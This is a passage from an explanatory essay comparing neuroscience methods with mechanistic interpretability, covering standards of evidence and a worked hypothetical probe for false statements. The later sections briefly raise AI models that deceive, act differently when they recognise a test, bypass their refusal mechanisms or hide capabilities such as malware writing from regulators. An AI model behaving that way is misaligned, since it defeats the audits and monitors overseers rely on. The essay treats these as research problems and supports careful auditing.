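| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

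None of the analyses revealed the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or how transistors combine into gates and gates into adders.

### Was the chip a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called comparing the chip to a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. Brains are also much more redundant, and they change as they learn, so their software is not separate from their hardware.

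*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, explains why the last difference matters. Engineers made the chip's levels independent so that the same transistors could run any program. We therefore have little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game. In brains and artificial networks, learning gradually adjusts the connections to improve the whole system's behaviour, which should make units that track something relevant to behaviour more common. The post points out that interpretability researchers have found many such units with much the same methods that failed on the chip.

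This is a good reason not to treat the chip's meaningless tuning curves as typical. A neuron's tuning to faces is much less likely to be a coincidence than a transistor's tuning to brightness. But learning doesn't guarantee that a well-tuned unit is important, as the tests on image networks showed, and the tests on randomised BERT showed that information in a network's activity need not come from its training.

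Another objection is that Jonas and Kording ran standard analyses without a hypothesis, which good neuroscientists don't do. They largely accept this. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had suspected the chip contained them, and that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. For example, they could have made the chip add pairs of numbers, only some of which required carrying a digit, and looked for transistors that mattered only when there was a carry. Course notes from Neuro4ML similarly suggest studying one action at a time, such as moving left, and disabling several parts together.

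The study shows that tuning curves, lesions and correlations can all look informative even when nobody understands the system, so researchers shouldn't accept them as explanations on their own. It doesn't show that neuroscience's methods can't work, but more data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it.

In the fly, however, the shortage of data was a real obstacle. Theorists had a good model in 1995, but researchers could not test it until they could film and stimulate chosen neurons. So the second premise is right about systems for which researchers have no good hypothesis, but much less so when they have one. Neuroscientists have since gained far better recordings, but Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, finds that their analysis tools have mostly changed little in a decade.

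### The same methods in both fields

Interpretability researchers have taken many of their methods from neuroscience. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides their work into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. The division follows a similar one in computational neuroscience.

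Neuroscientists and AI researchers now borrow each other's methods. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a type of sparse autoencoder that his group and its collaborators developed for brain recordings. They used it to separate two signals in the responses of dopamine neurons, one for how valuable an event is and one for how noticeable it is. Ba asks whether the components that such tools extract are the true ones, a question that is as hard to answer for neurons as for language models. The Transmitter's *Trading places* suggests that the fields are even exchanging goals, with neuroscientists ranking models by how well they predict brain activity and machine-learning researchers looking for circuits.

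But researchers who use the same method can hold different standards of explanation. One may stop when a probe succeeds, while another also compares it with random networks and changes the activity it reads. The third premise is therefore fair to a catalogue of features that people have named from their strongest examples, but less fair to studies that predict what an intervention will do and then perform it.

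### What full access changes

Which similarities between AI models and brains matter depends on what we want to infer. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that an artificial network can be a fair test of a method without working like a brain, as long as it doesn't violate the method's assumptions. Brains and artificial networks both have many units that combine weighted inputs, learn together and pass information to one another. These similarities are enough for a tuning curve or a lesion to mislead researchers in similar ways. Differences such as the brain's hundreds of types of neuron matter less for testing methods.

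The most important difference is that researchers can observe and change more in an AI model than in a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists many advantages of studying artificial networks. Two more are that researchers can study versions of a model saved during training and use AI systems to run experiments.

| Advantage | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
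|---|---|---|
| Every activation | Recording only the cells an electrode happens to detect | Ignoring units that are hard to describe |
| Every weight | Not knowing which parts connect, or how strongly | Working out what the connections compute together |
| Exact repetition | Noise, and changes in the system between sessions | Activity whose meaning changes with the text |
| Free intervention | Damage to neighbouring parts, and slow recovery | Self-repair, and activity that never occurs in normal use |
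| Training history | Seeing only the finished system | Deciding which changes in training caused a behaviour |
| Automated experiments | Too few people to test every unit | Vague hypotheses, and more false positives |

An artificial neuron responds identically each time it is given the same picture, so measuring its response takes far less work than measuring a biological neuron's. Suppose a biological neuron's firing rate varies between trials with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, and a researcher wants to measure the difference between its responses to two pictures with a standard error of 0.25. With n trials for each picture, the standard error is 5√(2/n), so the researcher needs 800 trials of each. With an artificial neuron, one run for each picture is enough. Those runs measure its response to only those two pictures, so to learn how it responds to cats in general, the researcher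 still has to choose a wide range of cat pictures.

Access to a model's weights is a bigger advantage than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is. An AI model's weights include the strength and sign of every connection. Image networks also have fewer distinct units to study, because they reuse the same ones across the picture. Olah estimates that human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones. Researchers in different laboratories can also study the same artificial neuron, such as the car detector known as 4c:447.

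Training history can help explain units that look strange in the finished model, like the neuron that progressed from "iy" to "do it yourself". The developers of the Pythia models published 154 saved versions of each model for this kind of research. Most companies don't publish such versions, and outside researchers can't examine the weights of the strongest models, so only a model's developers have many of these advantages.

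Access alone is not enough to explain a system. Jonas and Kording could see every connection and state of their chip, repeat each run exactly, and disable any part, yet their analyses did not explain how it worked. Access does give researchers a quick way to find out that an explanation is wrong. Lindsay recommends using an analysis to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then designing an experiment to test it. In a brain, the best experiment is often impossible, and researchers can attribute an unexplained result to a region they did not record or a change in the animal's state. They cannot do this when they have a complete record of a model's activity.

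One advantage neuroscientists have over AI researchers is that they can study the same system for decades. They have studied direction selectivity in the rabbit retina for about 60 years, and the compass circuit is much the same from one fly to the next. Companies replace their AI models every few months, sometimes with ones trained from scratch. Automated experiments could partly make up for this by letting researchers study each model faster.

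How much neuroscience's difficulties should worry us depends on what researchers are trying to explain. A small network that does modular addition is a lot like the fly's compass, since researchers know the variable, can check every answer, and have theories that make different predictions. Deception in a chatbot is more like a problem in the prefrontal cortex, because deception overlaps with role play, error and persuasion, and people may disagree about whether it has occurred in a new situation. Claims about concepts like deception carry the greatest risk of repeating neuroscience's mistakes, and they matter most for safety.

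## Criteria for claiming to understand a model

A team that says it has found how a model represents deception might mean that a probe can detect deceptive text, or that the model cannot deceive anyone without using that representation. Evidence for the first claim is far from enough to support the second. Since 2024 several groups have drawn on neuroscience, statistics and the philosophy of science to propose rules for matching claims to evidence.

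### The main proposals

Hu and colleagues set out five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information the model uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how parts with known roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

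They also warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The fifth principle leads back to the first, so they recommend working through the list repeatedly rather than once. For example, someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population can do the same job without it. Someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

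*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi et al., 2024) calls for an explanation at every level, from the task down to the parts. It adds a level to Marr's three, for the basic operations that make up an algorithm. Its example is how a model recalls that the capital of France is Paris. In a simplified version of the paper's algorithm, the model raises the scores of words associated with "France" and of words associated with "capital", adds the scores, and picks the highest-scoring word, which is Paris because it is associated with both. The basic operation could be a lookup, in which one vector detects a pattern and another adds the associated information. MLP layers could carry out this lookup.

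Researchers often start by studying a model's individual parts. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues showing that locating the layers that carry a fact doesn't guarantee that editing those layers will change it. Vilas and colleagues also call for "severe tests", experiments that would probably expose a wrong explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask how to choose between two explanations that both seem to work. This has already come up in practice, when two teams studied the same algorithmic task and published incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give the causal steps. Among explanations that qualify, they mainly favour those that are simple, that predict new data, and that are hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

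log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. Suppose a team says that a neuron responds to ships, and then finds that it also fires for steam engines. Adding "and steam engines" to the description makes it 10 bits longer. If the data become four times as probable, the team gains only 2 bits of accuracy (log₂ 4), so the patch isn't worth its cost. If they become a million times as probable, the gain is about 20 bits, and the original description was too easy to improve.

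Two other proposals are about how researchers word their claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence about correlations, about the average effect of an intervention, and about what would have happened on one particular input. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that 47–54% used wording that could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. Papers commonly say, for example, that a model "encodes" something when researchers have only decoded it. Language models did most of the labelling. Joshi and colleagues stress that loose wording doesn't make the findings wrong.

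In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say what would follow if it failed. For example, someone who patches a part of a model usually assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu read had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers reached the same result, but it adds little because the auditors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

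Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should also work with philosophers, and give an example where this led to better experiments. Early studies found probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, and the stated aim of one was to extract the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such probes often failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built better datasets and changed the models' activity along the directions they found, making the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

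### Must an explanation be unique, or short?

These proposals largely agree that decoding a variable doesn't show that the model uses it, that an intervention alone doesn't reveal a part's role, and that researchers should try to rule out rival explanations. They disagree about whether there is one right explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, says a model does have one true explanation, the "ur-explanation", which describes the model's own computation in terms of the structures it has learned. A proposed explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activity at each layer, even if another explanation gives the same outputs. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition.

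Joshi and colleagues propose requiring only as much uniqueness as the task needs. To classify inputs, researchers can use any set of axes that keeps the classes separable. To steer a model, they may need the right group of directions but not the right axes within it. To edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others, they need the individual elements. A team can therefore report which alternatives it has not ruled out and why they don't matter for the intended use.

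The other disagreement is about how long an explanation should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity because understanding involves compressing what we observe. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a theory shouldn't describe everything, since a map as large as the world would be useless. But a short explanation may leave out details that matter for safety. Perhaps people only need to understand the claim and the tests it has passed, while computers check the details. Even this would fail if a model relied on concepts that no person could understand. The companion paper calls these "alien concepts" and says interpretability depends on the conjecture that they are rare or absent.

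### A graded list of claims

The proposals can be combined into a list that runs from the easiest claim to the hardest. Each claim assumes the ones above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is present | A decoder beats chance and simple baselines on new inputs, with related variables varied separately | Accuracy falls to chance once a related variable no longer gives the answer away |
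| The model uses it | Changing this information, and little else, affects behaviour more than random changes of the same size | Behaviour stays the same when researchers change every copy of the information and prevent self-repair |
| It plays a stated role | An intervention changes the later quantities it should and leaves others alone, where a rival account predicts otherwise | The predicted quantity doesn't change, or the rival's prediction comes true |
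| It belongs to a stated algorithm | Swapping each intermediate step gives the outputs the algorithm predicts, using a simple map that fails on random networks | The outputs consistently match a different algorithm |
| Nothing else important is going on | A definition of "important", a limit on what the unexplained parts can do on any intended input, and searches that reliably find planted faults | One important behaviour that the explanation leaves out |

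Researchers must also state which models, inputs and situations each claim covers. When random networks match the trained model, as they did with BERT and sentiment, the result weakens the first claim but does not refute it.

### A hypothetical claim about falsehood

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team trains a probe on a chat model's activity as it processes 2,000 short statements, half of them false. The activity is taken from halfway through the model's layers, at the last token of each statement. The probe correctly classifies 93% of 1,000 new statements, and the team announces that the probe's direction represents "this statement is false".

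**The probe passes the random-network baseline.** The team trains the same kind of probe on 99 networks with random weights. The best of these probes is right 66% of the time, perhaps because words such as "never" are more common in the false statements. No random network matches the trained model, so p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01.

**The claim passes the test of intervention with a predicted side effect.** The team increases the activity along the direction while the model reads 200 true statements, keeping it within the range that ordinary text produces. If the direction represents falsehood, the model should now answer "No" when asked whether a statement is true. A direction that only made "No" more likely would have the same effect, so the team also predicts that the model will answer "Yes" when asked whether the statement is false. The first answer changes for 148 statements (74%) and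 the second for 136 (68%), compared with about 3% for random directions. Removing the direction lowers the model's accuracy at judging statements only from 95% to 88%, so the model has other ways of judging them.

The probe partly failed the test of new contexts. It correctly classifies 90% of medical statements and 87% of statements in French. But after long conversations in which the user and the model have come to agree on false claims, it correctly classifies only 31% of statements on those topics, which is worse than guessing.

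The result only partly replicates in another copy of the model, trained from a different random seed. There is no reason to expect the two models' directions to match, so the team repeats the whole procedure. The new probe is 91% accurate, but the intervention changes the first answer 70% of the time and the second answer only 25% of the time. In this model, the direction may mostly make "No" more likely.

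**Rival explanations: one ruled out, one partly right.** Perhaps the direction tracks surprising text. The team tests surprising truths and common misconceptions, and finds that falsehood raises the score by 1.8 and surprise by only 0.4. Or perhaps it stands for "false according to the conversation". The team uses role plays to separate the two kinds of falsehood. If w is 1 when a statement is false in the world and c is 1 when it is false in the conversation, the average scores fit

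score = 0.1 + 0.8w + 1.0c

The direction responds both to whether a statement is false and to whether it has been accepted in the conversation, which neuroscientists would call linear mixed selectivity. The probe classifies a statement as false if it scores above 1.0. False statements that have been accepted in the conversation score only 0.9 on average, which explains why the probe fails in long conversations.

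The team revises its claim and writes down three predictions before looking at a set of customer-service conversations. The probe should catch at least 80% of the model's false statements if nobody has accepted the falsehood earlier, catch fewer than half if somebody has, and wrongly flag at most 5% of true statements. The first two predictions are correct, with the probe catching 84% and 38%, but the third is wrong because the probe flags 9% of true statements.

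The team may now claim this much:

> In the first model, at the layer and token tested, this direction carries information about whether a short statement is false, both in fact and according to the conversation. Increasing activity along it makes the model more likely to judge a true statement false, with either wording of the question. The probe is unreliable once a falsehood has been accepted in the conversation.

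The team has shown that the information is present in both models. It has shown a role for the direction only in the first model, and that role is narrower than the original label suggested. It has no evidence about the wider algorithm or what else the model does with falsehoods. It also can't conclude from a high score that the model is lying. Williams and colleagues give the usual definition of lying as stating something one doesn't believe, and the model may be writing fiction or making an honest mistake.

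### Claiming that nothing dangerous was missed

The last claim in the table is the hardest because it covers everything the researchers did not find. One counterexample refutes it, and no number of successful tests proves it. Suppose a model behaves well in n randomly chosen conversations. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

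(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 good conversations, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day in a model that has a million conversations a day. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Safety decisions often depend on this claim anyway. A developer who has found the mechanism behind a model's refusals still needs to know whether the model can bypass it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that developers can't test every input, so they need to understand how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this error, but it made sense once researchers had found neurons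 that respond to both images and text. Knowing a mechanism can therefore reveal a danger that tests miss, but it is much harder to show that no other such mechanism exists.

Even for one task, completeness is difficult to check. A common criterion compares a proposed circuit C with the full model M after researchers remove the same parts K from both. If F measures performance, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

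should be small for every possible K. Take the earlier system whose output is max(A, B), with both signals at 5. A circuit containing only A gives the right output, 5. But if we remove A from both, the circuit gives 0 and the full system still gives 5, so the circuit has left out the backup. A circuit of 30 parts has more than a billion possible sets K, and passing on all of them would still tell us about only one task.

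A stronger approach, called compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's worst-case performance. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which is exact but impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A good explanation allows a shorter proof by showing that many inputs can be handled together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate this approach highly, but wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, so it would help less here.

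Researchers also have to decide what counts as dangerous. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators, another keeps public figures' home addresses private, and a third withholds a diagnosis while sending someone with chest pain to emergency care. A search for "concealment" would find all three, but only the first is a reason to change the model.

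A more realistic goal is to measure how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of containing a certain kind of hidden fault, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 90% of such faults, the chance falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If it catches half, the chance falls only to about 5%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by deliberately planting faults in models, though natural faults may be harder to find.

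### The cost of strict criteria

If every paper had to meet all these standards, researchers would publish fewer early ideas, and some of the unpublished ones would have led to good explanations. Vilas and colleagues defend incomplete "sketches" of a mechanism, noting that accounts of how models recall facts improved as later studies filled in the gaps. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to apply all five principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a science may begin by cataloguing what it finds, but warn that listing a model's features could become like naming beetles without asking how they evolved or lived together.

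Researchers can avoid much of this work if they can publish modest claims as such and leave the demanding tests until someone wants to rely on a stronger claim.

How strong the claim needs to be depends on the use. A reliable probe may be enough for the filters and monitors discussed earlier, but someone editing a model should know what the edited part does and what else depends on it. For either purpose, success on a test task is enough only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail in use, as Joshi and colleagues argue. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that studying a whole system can take much more time and labour than explaining single decisions, so it makes most sense where a failure could do serious harm.
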